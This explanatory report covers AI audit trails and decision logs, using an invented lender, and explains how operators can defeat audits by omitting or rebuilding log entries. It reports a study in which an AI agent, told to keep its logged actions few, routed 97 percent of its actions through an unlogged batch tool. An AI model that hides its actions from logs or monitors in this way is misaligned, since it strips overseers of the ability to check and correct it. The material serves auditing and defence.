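# Logs, Inspection Points and Explanations in AI Decision Systems: What Auditors Can Verify and How Operators Can Defeat Them

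## What transparency hooks are and who controls them

Lenders, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. A transparency hook is a part of such a system that records, exposes or explains the system's behaviour for someone outside it. The phrase is descriptive and has no settled definition. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrases "missing hooks" and "approval hook", apparently for places in the code where a program ought to log an action or wait for a person's consent, but never defines "hook".

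Transparency hooks come in three kinds. The first is the decision log, in which the system automatically records the inputs to each decision, the model version, the output, any human intervention and any change to the system.

An inspection point is an interface through which an outsider can query the system or examine its data, code or internals. Black-box access lets the outsider only send inputs and see outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what auditors need to see, treats this as the minimum. White-box access also lets the outsider examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal computations.

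A reason-giving interface states why the system decided as it did. It may show how much each input counted, give a counterfactual (the change to the application that would have reversed the decision), or print written reasoning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) cites a report in which NIST, the US standards institute, asks that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". An interface can print fluent reasons that don't meet this standard, because producing a reason is easier than producing the true one.

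### A lender, its applicants and its suppliers

An invented lender uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants, and the model approves 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The approval rates are therefore 60 and 40 percent, and the 20-percentage-point difference is called the demographic parity gap. The gap alone does not prove unfair treatment, since the groups may differ in income or debt, but an auditor would want to compute it. The lender also says in its brochures that a loan officer reviews every refusal.

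The operator is the organisation that controls the running system, its logs and its interfaces. Here the operator is the lender, even though it bought the model from a vendor and rents its servers from a hosting company. The auditor is an outside party that checks the system against stated criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists audit firms, standards bodies, researchers, civil-society groups and government agencies among the possible auditors. Companies also run internal audits, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard them as independent and seldom see the results.

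The applicants see less than anyone else involved, although they have the most at stake. Each has a letter that gives only their own outcome, so none of them can see the gap in outcomes.

When one company supplies a language model and another trains it further, no single organisation controls the model's whole life. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a fictional bank that further trains a vendor's model to answer mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the product was unsuitable. The bank's risk team has to work out which version was running, with what settings, and who approved it. They write that in many real deployments these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The vendor holds another part of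 the history.

An auditor who arrives at the lender will have at least four questions.

- **Which model made each decision?** A company may run several versions at once. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who write about the companies building the most capable general-purpose models, warn that an audit can clear the best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the firm.
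- **On what inputs?** The income that an applicant typed may differ from the income that reached the model, if some step in between filled in or corrected the field.
- **Did a person intervene?** Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that a logged confirmation is evidence of a click under somebody's account. It is no evidence of what that person understood.
- **Does the system treat the two groups alike?** To answer this the auditor needs every decision, or a fair sample of them, and also each applicant's group, which the lender may never have recorded.

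### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened and judge it. A lender could have an auditable system that nobody audits, or undergo yearly audits without giving the auditors any usable evidence.

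Nian and colleagues argue that no AI agent (a program in which a language model acts by calling tools) can be accountable without auditability. They break auditability into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If it can't, the answers to the other four are unreliable too. The framework is a position that has not yet been tested as a procedure, and they say they have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system along these lines.

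Transparency hooks also differ from transparency and explainability. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system, and "explainability" to mean making its workings understandable to people. The lender could publish a long description of its model and send every applicant a clear reason, and still leave an auditor no way to compare either with what the model did.

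An auditor also needs a definite claim to check. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A loan officer reviews every refusal" gives no policy version, period, record or writer. An auditable version might begin, "In March, under version 3 of the credit policy, a signed-in loan officer recorded a review of each refusal before the letter went out." It would then specify that the review system holds the reviews, that an outside mailing firm holds the list of letters, and that one letter without a review disproves the claim. The records can then contradict the claim, support it, or leave it undecidable because something necessary is missing.

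### Five stages between a decision and a finding

On 4 March the model refuses an applicant from group B. Evidence of that refusal has to pass through several parties before it can appear in an auditor's findings. Ojewale and colleagues divide an audit trail into three layers, which capture events, store them and let auditors use them. It is easier to see who controls what if we add the event itself as a first step and split "use" into release and checking, because the evidence passes from one party to another between those two.

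| Stage | What happens to the refusal | Who controls the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The model receives the application and returns a refusal | The operator, or the vendor if the model runs on the vendor's servers |
| Capture | Software writes an entry in the log | The operator, whose engineers choose what triggers an entry and which fields it has |
| Storage | A database keeps the entry for months or years | The operator, often on a hosting company's machines |
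| Release | Someone exports the entry or opens an interface to it | The operator, within limits that a law or contract may set |
| Checking | The auditor compares the entry with the policy and with other evidence | The auditor |

The auditor controls only the last of the five stages. Even a good auditor cannot make up for a failure at an earlier stage, because nobody can later add a field that was never captured.

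A system can fail to record evidence even when nobody means to hide it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write software. A program called a harness runs the agent, carries messages between the model and its tools, and writes the record of the run. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, such rejections left gaps in 19 of the records, all of which looked complete and orderly. Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they kept their own log of the traffic outside the harness. Misleading records were less common overall. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared with their own log, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

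Someone other than the operator can store the logs. Ojewale and colleagues mention, among other arrangements, a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. They also ask who should control access to logs and how long logs should be kept, but answer only that access should be legitimate, proportionate and itself open to audit.

Financial auditors are familiar with the release problem. The US regulator of company auditors, the PCAOB (2025), has a rule for electronic information that originates outside a company but reaches the auditor through it. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor must test this information and understand where it came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The same concern arises if the lender forwards the vendor's usage report as a spreadsheet, because the lender could have changed the vendor's figures before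 sending them.

### Careless, minimal and determined operators

How much an auditor can rely on the first four stages depends on what sort of operator runs them. A careless operator has nothing in particular to hide, but its logs are patchy because nobody made them a priority.

Other operators do only the legal minimum, keeping the records the law names and giving auditors only what they have a right to demand. They can frustrate an audit this way without making a false statement. Zhao and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to log events automatically but does not specify which records would settle a given claim, so a lender might comply with the logging duty without keeping the records needed to settle the claim about its loan officers.

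A determined operator is willing to spend money, alter its system and risk penalties to keep an auditor from learning something.

Brundage and colleagues make much the same distinction in their four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months with black-box access and a limited set of documents, and take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find glaring faults but not intentional concealment. The second level takes months and adds internal records and staff interviews. Auditors can then find negligence, sloppiness and cherry-picking of favourable test results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The third level adds white-box access and several years of continuous monitoring, which should catch most concealment. Only the fourth level is meant to detect deliberate deception by a well-resourced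 company.

They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. In January 2026 they judged the third level at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible, but thought the fourth might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. These estimates and judgments concern developers of frontier models. Auditing one lender's scoring model should be a smaller job, but the order of difficulty probably carries over. An audit that would expose a careless lender's problems may miss those that a lender is determined to hide.

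Auditors cannot easily sort operators into these types, because the same gap in the records can have an innocent or a guilty cause. In one case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a firm loses an hour of server records while moving its storage, including any record of the approval that one email required. They classify the email as "undecidable". Reporting a violation would be an error, since the approval may have happened even though no record of it remains. That seems right, but an operator determined to hide a violation would also hope for this verdict.

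### The party under audit usually keeps the record

The central difficulty is that the organisation under audit usually builds and runs the tools used to check it. It writes the log, hosts the inspection point and programs the interface that explains decisions. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence in financial audits, generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from internal company sources alone. AI auditors have mostly had to rely on internal evidence. In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* described developers as testing their proprietary systems mainly in-house and disclosing methods and results selectively.

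Dai and colleagues had a language model read the source code of sixteen frameworks for building and running AI agents, quoting file and line for each verdict. They wanted to see whether any framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the software wrote about itself. A model from another vendor repeated the exercise and also found none. The survey doesn't cover bank lending systems, so it cannot show how lenders keep their logs, but it does show that builders of a new class of decision-making software have not made independent records the default.

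A log from the operator alone is not enough, because records may be missing from it. Suppose the lender promises to keep the demographic parity gap to 10 points or less, and gives the auditor a log showing 600 approvals among 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 among 800 from group B. If the log is complete, the approval rates are 60 and 50 percent, and the lender has kept its promise. But if 1,000 people from group B applied and 200 of the refusals never reached the log, group B's rate is 40 percent and the true gap is 20 points. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads nothing else must return "undecidable", since "supported" would be wrong if refusals are missing and "contradicted" would be wrong if none are.

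Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound rule can ever return "supported" for a claim that every action met a policy if the audited party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record. This holds even if the party can only omit actions, not invent them. Contradicting such a claim is easier. For example, one applicant's genuine refusal letter would disprove the claim that an officer reviews every refusal if it had no matching entry in a complete review log that the lender could not alter.

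Reading the operator's log more closely does not help much either. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration to each of 115 agent records, and three people judged each record. By majority vote, they flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the unaltered ones as altered.

A trusted second source does help, that is, evidence of the system's real behaviour that the operator does not supply or control. If the vendor's meter counted 2,000 scoring requests in March and the lender's log has 1,800 entries, the auditor knows that 200 are missing, though not yet how those applications ended. Dai and colleagues tested the idea with their outside account of what passed between harness and model. They compared it with the harness's own record, using rules they had set before the records existed, and caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

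In that experiment, the researchers ran the second source themselves. A lender, however, chooses and pays its vendor and its hosting company. Brundage and colleagues concede that several parties acting in collusion could defeat even an audit at their third level.

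## What a decision log records and which questions it can answer

An auditor can use a vendor's meter to find that the lender's log is 200 entries short. The meter doesn't show which version of the model made the other 1,800 decisions, what income figure the model used, or whether a loan officer looked at the result. An auditor can learn those things only if somebody wrote code to record them as the system ran.

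### How events reach the log

An emitter, as Ojewale and colleagues call it, is a piece of code that engineers attach at a point where something happens that an auditor may later want to know about. Each time it happens, the emitter writes a structured record, called an event. Events share a set of named fields and use stable identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor's program can find every event concerning one model and sort them by time.

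Some emitters run during training and write a `FineTuneStart` event when a training run begins, an `Evaluation` event with the test results, and a `CheckpointSaved` event when the program stores a copy of the model. These events record the code version, the dataset version and the training settings.

Others run when engineers put the model into service. `DeploymentCompleted` records when a version goes live, and `ServingConfigChanged` records a change to a setting that affects the model's behaviour. The lender's most important such setting is the cutoff score below which the model refuses a loan.

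Once the model is handling applications, an emitter in the web server writes `InferenceRequestMetadata` when a request arrives and `InferenceResponseMetadata` when the server sends its answer. Monitoring software adds events such as `IncidentOpened` and `DriftDetected`, which signals that the system's data or results have started to depart from their earlier pattern.

The design also has people enter certain events themselves, because software cannot observe a committee deciding. An `Approval` authorises a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A `RiskWaiver` permits a departure from a standard control, within stated limits of time or scope. An `Attestation` is a statement about, for example, licensing or the completeness of testing. Each records who decided, the reason, the models or deployments covered, any conditions, and the supporting documents. If the lender's risk committee approved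 the model only for loans up to $10,000, an auditor could compare that condition with the loans the model decided. An industry could make some events compulsory, for instance by requiring an `Approval` before any `DeploymentCompleted`.

Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library to show that the design works with common tools. Developers can attach the training emitter with a few lines of code, and a command-line program prompts staff for approvals and waivers. They present the library as a proof of concept, not a full governance platform. They designed it for language models, but the same structure would suit a credit model.

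Their core schema has eleven fields and an optional signature. Under it, the refusal of 4 March might produce this invented entry:

```
event_id       ev-20418
timestamp      2026-03-04T10:12:07Z
system         loan-scoring
actor          service:scorer
event_type     InferenceResponseMetadata
model_id       credit-risk-3.2
dataset_id     past-loans-2025
deployment_id  personal-loans-01
details        application: A-7731
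               credit_policy: version 3
               income_used: 31,000
               score: 0.41, cutoff: 0.50
               outcome: refuse
prev_hash      77ab...1f
curr_hash      c20e...94
```

The last two fields are hashes, short values that are computed from data and change if the data change. They link each entry to the one before it, which helps an auditor detect later alterations.

The entry identifies the model that refused the loan. It records the income that reached the model but not the income the applicant typed. It contains nothing about a loan officer or the applicant's group.

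Everything specific to lending is under `details`, a field whose contents the core schema doesn't specify. The serving emitter in the Python library records much less than this entry. It stores hashes of the request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview. A lender could install it as published and have no record of anyone's income or score.

### Five conditions for a usable record

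Nian and colleagues want an audit to answer five questions, each corresponding to a condition on the record. They propose ways to measure how far a record meets each condition.

| Condition | What the record needs | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Every relevant action, in enough detail to reconstruct it | Share of actions with any record; average share of the necessary fields in those records |
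| Lifecycle coverage | Every phase of a run, including retries, fallbacks and approvals | Share of phases observed; amount of activity in the unobserved ones |
| Policy checkability | The fields on which each rule depends | Share of rules that the record can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the component that acted back to whoever started the task | Share of actions with a complete chain |
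| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes | A four-step scale from no protection to digital signatures |

The two measures of action recoverability detect different faults. If the lender made 2,000 decisions and logged 1,800, its action coverage is 0.9. If an auditor needs eight fields to reconstruct a decision and every entry has six of them, record fidelity is 0.75. Fidelity is averaged only over recorded actions, so it stays at 0.75 however many entries are missing. A log that listed every decision but recorded only the time of each would have perfect coverage and fidelity close to zero.

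Lifecycle coverage matters because a complete entry can still mislead when its context is missing. If the model refused an applicant, an officer corrected the income, and the model refused again, a log that keeps only the last attempt would show one ordinary refusal. The share of phases observed can also hide large gaps. Nian and colleagues point out that a record with 90 percent of its phases might lack one step or a thousand, so they also measure how much activity the missing phases contained.

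A system counts as auditable in their framework if seven of these measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment, but the framework includes no guidance on where to set them. A more basic problem is that several of the measures compare the record with what the system actually did. Researchers know this in a laboratory, but an auditor who has only the log does not.

### One missing field can leave a rule undecidable

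The checkable version of the lender's claim was that in March a signed-in loan officer recorded a review of each refusal before the refusal letter went out. To test it, an auditor needs at least the outcome, the officer's user account, and the times of the review and the letter.

Proposition 1 of Nian and colleagues covers this situation. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields it requires, and S the non-empty set of steps whose records could help to decide it. If some field in F is absent from the record of every step in S, then the verdict on π is "undecidable". This follows because a rule is decidable only if the recorded fields, pooled across all the steps in S, include everything in F.

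The loan entry records the outcome but not the reviewer or the review time. The rule may still be decidable, because S also includes the reviews themselves. If the officers' review screen has its own emitter, its events may contain the missing fields. Otherwise, those fields were not recorded, and logging more scoring events in the same format would not help an auditor decide whether the lender followed the rule.

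Nian and colleagues say that this is "not a deep result", and it comes close to restating what "required" means. It matters in practice because engineers choose the fields long before anyone anticipates the dispute in which they will be needed. The proposition also works in only one direction. A reviewer's name on one refusal puts the field into the pool, but it proves nothing about the other 999 refusals.

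A missing log entry is evidence that an event did not happen only if the system records such events and the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical emails from an AI agent whose owner requires a person to approve each one. The agent's record of the first email cites a permission number, which the auditor can look up in the log of a separate authorisation server. The record of the second contains only a confirmation click in the agent's own interface. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no permission for the second email, so the auditor can find a violation. If the server had never logged permissions, the missing entry would not have been evidence of a violation.

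The operator usually decides which fields a log contains, and it may leave out the decisive one by accident or on purpose. Standard-setters can leave one out too. Zhao and colleagues examined a September 2026 draft on managing AI agents' identities from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

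*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the facts that a court or regulator may need to establish. A basic action log records what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Janssen argues that such a log cannot show whether a person was able to intervene, because that depends on who had the authority to override the system and how long they had to use it. For the lender, the log would also need to record the officer's powers at the time and the interval between the refusal and the letter. The log also cannot show whether someone's delegated authority was valid when they used it, unless it records when that authority began, what it covered and whether anyone had revoked it.

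Under Janssen's general criterion, a record must tie events to the relevant legal category and contain the relation on which the finding depends, such as who authorised whom. Janssen predicts that more logs without these additions will be of little further use. The prediction is plausible but untested. Janssen designed an experiment in which three expert panels would judge the same cases from different kinds of record, but the July 2026 report gives no results. The criterion does not cover fairness, because it applies to findings about particular events and not to patterns across many events, such as the demographic parity gap.

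### What the tests of the framework measured

Nian and colleagues support their position with three sets of results, all from tools that they or their co-authors built.

Aegis is a tool that sits between an AI agent and the tools it calls. Before a call runs, Aegis extracts the text from its arguments, scans that text for signs of risk, applies the operator's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of calls. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent) and blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set.

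A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a delay of 8 milliseconds hardly matters to an agent. The delay would be a larger share of a fast credit model's response time, but an applicant waiting for a letter would not notice it. The test makes it hard for an operator to argue that such recording is impractically slow. It does not establish that the records are enough for an audit, and Aegis recorded which component made each call more reliably than it recorded the chain of delegation behind the call.

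The second set of results comes from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security flaws, 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability. An attacker who exploits such a flaw may be able to corrupt the record, which is a reason to suspect that projects with many flaws also keep poor evidence. But the scan did not measure the evidence itself, and repairing all 617 flaws would not ensure that the projects keep usable logs.

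The third concerns what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), on which Nian was also first author, describes a method for texts that several agents write together. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of tokens (words or parts of words) in a pattern set by that agent's secret key. A trusted auditor who holds a register of the keys can later scan the text and estimate which agent wrote each part.

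In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, attribution to the right agent fell to between 21 and 24 percent, compared with 0 to 4 percent for other methods. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of recovery cannot check compliance with a policy or repair an altered record. The operator must also build in the signals before anything goes wrong. The method would be useless for a loan refusal, because a score and a one-word outcome are too short to contain a hidden pattern.

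### Activity that bypasses the emitters

An emitter records only what passes through it. If the lender's staff export 500 applications and score them overnight with a separate script, the web server's emitter will capture none of those decisions. Even a batch job that runs through the server may leave only a single entry reading "batch completed".

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured how many actions logs can miss this way. An AI agent working through office tickets had a tool that could run a script of many operations in one call. The agent's own trace and a gateway's log each recorded one call per script, while the test environment counted every operation. The agent performed 86 percent of its 1,283 actions through this tool. A second model, told to keep its count of logged actions low, used the tool for 97 percent of its actions.

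Auditors can sometimes estimate how many actions are missing from every log by using capture-recapture, a method statisticians also use to count hidden populations. Suppose one log of the lender's decisions has 1,500 entries, a second has 1,200, and 1,000 decisions appear in both. The second log contains 1,000 of the 1,500 decisions in the first, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all decisions, the total is 1,200 ÷ ⅔ = 1,800. The two logs together contain only 1,700 different decisions, so about 100 are in neither.

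This works only if the logs lose records independently of each other, or if the model accounts for any dependence between their losses. Theodoro tested a version of it on a live system by repeatedly killing and restarting the components that carried the logs. Of 300 planned runs, Theodoro excluded 23 for integrity problems. In 269 of the other 277, the 95 percent interval contained the true number of actions. If the 23 are counted as failures, the result no longer demonstrates the 90 percent success rate that Theodoro had set as a target. Without a separate record of the system's state after the actions, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

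Theodoro also simulated other patterns of loss on recorded data. The interval contained the true value only 19 percent of the time when the logs lost a fifth more of the operations that the end-state record could not capture, and 56 percent of the time when they lost records in blocks of twelve. Nothing in the output showed that the estimate had failed. A determined operator could exploit this, since removing awkward refusals from every log would create the kind of dependence that the method cannot detect. Capture-recapture is better suited to accidental loss, and even then somebody has to check the design of the logs first.

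### Unrecorded events and recorded events that never took effect

If the log has no review for application A-7731, either no officer reviewed it or the review wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of lifecycle coverage does not distinguish these cases, and they suggest that systems write explicit markers when a phase begins and ends. The lender's software could also write "no review took place" whenever it refused an application without one. If both entries were missing, that would then point to a fault in the recording. But the lender's own code writes all these records, so they help auditors much more when the lender is careless than when it is trying to deceive them.

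Ordinary faults can also erase real events from a log. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied a service that decides whether an AI agent's tool calls may run. The service saves each decision to a database before returning it, and returns no decision if it cannot save one. Shaw tested it with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, frozen components and full storage, over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client had exactly one matching record.

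Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed each write before the data were on disk. In five runs with a crash, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received. The checks for tampering still passed every time, because the surviving entries were intact. Shaw notes that several published designs take similar risks. One widely used policy engine holds its decision logs in memory and discards the oldest when space runs out. The makers of a gateway for language models reported that their first audit queue had silently lost data in production.

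The opposite error occurred even when the safe setting was on. In Shaw's main test, the service recorded 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 for which the answer arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that had stopped waiting could have refused a call that the log listed as allowed. Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot assume a recorded call ran.

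The lender could have the same problem. Its log may contain an approval that the website did not receive in time, so the applicant went to a manual queue and was refused. An auditor who computed approval rates from the scoring log would count that person as approved. To find the real outcome, the auditor would have to match the log against the letters sent or the money paid out.

### Order in time is not a cause

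Even a complete and accurate log would leave some questions unanswered. Ojewale and colleagues write that an audit trail shows the order of events and the links between them, but not that one event caused another.

Suppose the log records a `ServingConfigChanged` event on 1 March that raised the cutoff from 0.45 to 0.50, and refusals for group B then jumped. The new cutoff may be responsible, but applicants' debts may also have risen that month, or the vendor may have changed how it cleans income data. The change made no difference to application A-7731, which scored 0.41 and would have been refused under either cutoff. The auditor can tell this only because the entry includes the score. To explain the whole jump, the auditor would have to apply the old cutoff to the March applications and count how many outcomes change, which requires either the stored scores or access to the model.

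The gap is wider with agents. Nian and colleagues observe that a trace typically records what each step did but not which earlier information it relied on. An auditor may see that an agent read a customer's file and then sent an email, but still have to infer whether the agent used anything from the file in the email.

### Privacy and the cost of keeping records

Speed is one good reason for operators to record less, at least at high volume. In Shaw's system, writing the record took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision under light load. One customer could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second before delays became excessive, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9 across five repetitions. Shaw ran these tests on a single laptop, so the figures don't show what such systems can do in general. Shaw also cites a prototype by Beshane that handled 27,193 requests a second when it held records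 in memory and about 242 when it saved each one to disk.

The invented lender would be well within these limits. At 58.5 decisions a second, its 2,000 applications for March would take about 34 seconds to process, and at two kilobytes each, the log entries would take up four megabytes. The limits matter more for large services that run continuously, which Ojewale and colleagues expect to produce millions of records. They argue that auditors will need software to summarise the records and pick out anomalies, since people are unlikely to manage by reading them.

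Privacy is the more serious objection. A loan log detailed enough to check would hold every applicant's income and debts, and perhaps their ethnicity. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content in logs to a minimum, preferring metadata to full text, and using hashes or redacted summaries that point to fuller records with stricter access controls. They also warn against using logs to monitor staff, which is a fair concern if the log records who carried out each review and when.

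Redaction can recreate the problem in Proposition 1, because a deleted field is as useless to an auditor as one that was never recorded. Hashes only partly ease the conflict. If the log stores a hash of each application, an applicant can supply a copy of the original and the auditor can check it against the hash. But the auditor cannot use the hashes to compare incomes across the two groups. Nian and colleagues list selective recording, redaction and controlled access as possible compromises, but concede that they have not established which would keep a record good enough for an audit.

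For records kept by a second party, Zhao and colleagues propose storing only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. The lender could do the same with its own log by first settling its claims and then recording only the fields those claims require. This is sensible for claims that somebody has thought of, but if an auditor suspects two years later that the model penalises certain postcodes, the log may not include postcodes.

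An operator can also use privacy as a pretext for dropping an inconvenient field. The audit trail designed by Ojewale and colleagues provides a modest check on this because it also records the logging and retention policy. If the lender stopped recording applicants' groups in February, an auditor could at least look up when the policy changed, who approved the change and what reason they gave.

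## How a log can be protected against later alteration

An auditor who looks up when the lender stopped recording applicants' groups has to trust that nobody has since edited or deleted the entry for that change. In an ordinary database, anyone with the right password could do either. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, which means an auditor can detect later changes even though nothing prevents them.

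### A hash chain over four loan entries

Ojewale and colleagues compute their hashes with SHA-256, which turns an input of any size into a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second input with the same hash.

In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it. Shaw writes this as

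hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the i-th entry in a fixed format and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so Ojewale and colleagues put the word "GENESIS" in its place.

Suppose the lender's log began three entries before the refusal of application A-7731. With invented hashes, cut to four characters, it might read:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
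|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-7728, approve | GENESIS | 5d1e |
| 2 | A-7729, refuse | 5d1e | a093 |
| 3 | A-7730, approve | a093 | 77ab |
| 4 | A-7731, refuse | 77ab | c20e |

Someone at the lender now changes entry 2 from "refuse" to "approve". An auditor's program recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 4c6f, which doesn't match the a093 in the log. The person who made the change could replace a093 with 4c6f, but entry 3 would still list a093 as the hash of the previous entry. Correcting entry 3 would change its hash and break the link to entry 4. The program that Ojewale and colleagues wrote replays the chain this way and reports the position of the first mismatch.

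A chain protects its newest entries least. If the editor deletes entry 4, the remaining three still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but it can confirm this only if the auditor already knows the last hash or the number of entries. The seven decisions that Shaw's database lost in crashes were all at the end of their chains, so the chains still passed every check.

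The editor can also hide the change by computing new hashes for entries 2, 3 and 4. The log then ends in, say, b81d instead of c20e, and every link is correct. Only someone who had kept a copy of c20e could detect the change. Rebuilding the log is quick. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports that writing one chained entry in Python took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, the lender could rebuild all 2,000 entries for March in about a tenth of a second.

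### Signatures and keys that change

The lender can add a digital signature to each entry using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A clerk who can edit the database but does not have access to the private key then cannot rebuild a valid chain. Signatures also make it hard for the lender to disown an entry it has handed over. If an auditor copied entry 2 in March and received a different entry 2 in June, both with valid signatures, the auditor could prove that the lender had signed two versions.

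An intruder who takes over the logging machine also gets the key that protects the log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that needs little computation and stops such an intruder from reading entries made before the break-in or changing them without detection. Methods of this type use forward-secure keys. In a simple version, the machine hashes its current key after each entry to make the next key, then erases the old one. An intruder who arrives at entry 1,000 finds only key 1,000 and cannot reverse the hash to get key 999. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, so it can compute all the others and check the whole log.

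Neither technique stops an operator that controls the keys from altering the log. The operator can sign a rebuilt chain as easily as the original, and it can keep a copy of the first key instead of erasing it. If it has also published nothing externally, no one else has a record that could contradict the rebuilt log. Forward-secure keys are useful when an attacker breaks into an honest lender's systems, but they do little for an auditor who distrusts the lender.

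Nian and colleagues use a four-level scale to grade how well a record is protected. The last column of the table below shows what an operator that controls the storage and the keys can still do at each level.

| Level | Definition | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing reveals a change | Change any entry |
| 1, append-only | The store does not allow deletion or reordering, but no cryptography binds the entries | Change entries if it can override the store's rules |
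| 2, hash-chained | Each entry includes the hash of the one before | Rebuild the chain from the changed entry onwards |
| 3, signed | Entries or batches also have digital signatures | Rebuild the chain and sign it again |

Most systems are at the bottom of the scale. Only two of the agent-auditing approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. But a signed log that nobody outside the operator has seen gets the same top grade as one whose latest hash goes to a regulator every night. If the operator is determined to alter the log, whether an outsider holds that hash probably matters more to an auditor than any step on the scale.

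### Merkle trees make single entries cheap to check

If the lender sends its latest hash to a regulator every night, it can no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed, because the new chain would not match the regulator's copy. But anyone checking one applicant's entry against that hash also needs every later entry. In a log of a million entries at two kilobytes each, those could amount to two gigabytes of other people's loan records.

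A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each of the four loan entries to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ with h₂ to get h₁₂, and h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄. Finally, it hashes h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get a single value, the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* uses the same four-record tree to show that changing any record changes every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that the refusal of A-7731 is in the log, the lender gives the applicant the entry and two hashes, h₃ and h₁₂. The applicant hashes the entry to get h₄, combines it with h₃ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. The applicant doesn't see anyone else's record during this check.

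Doubling the log's length adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree-based log for cases in which nobody trusts the party that keeps it. Auditors can challenge that party to prove that an entry is still present, or that the log is consistent with an earlier root, meaning that nothing recorded by then has changed or vanished. In benchmarks, the design handled over 1,750 events and over 8,000 audits a second. Checks are therefore fast enough to run constantly, and they are necessary because the tree protects the log only if someone asks for proofs.

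### Outside witnesses have to compare notes

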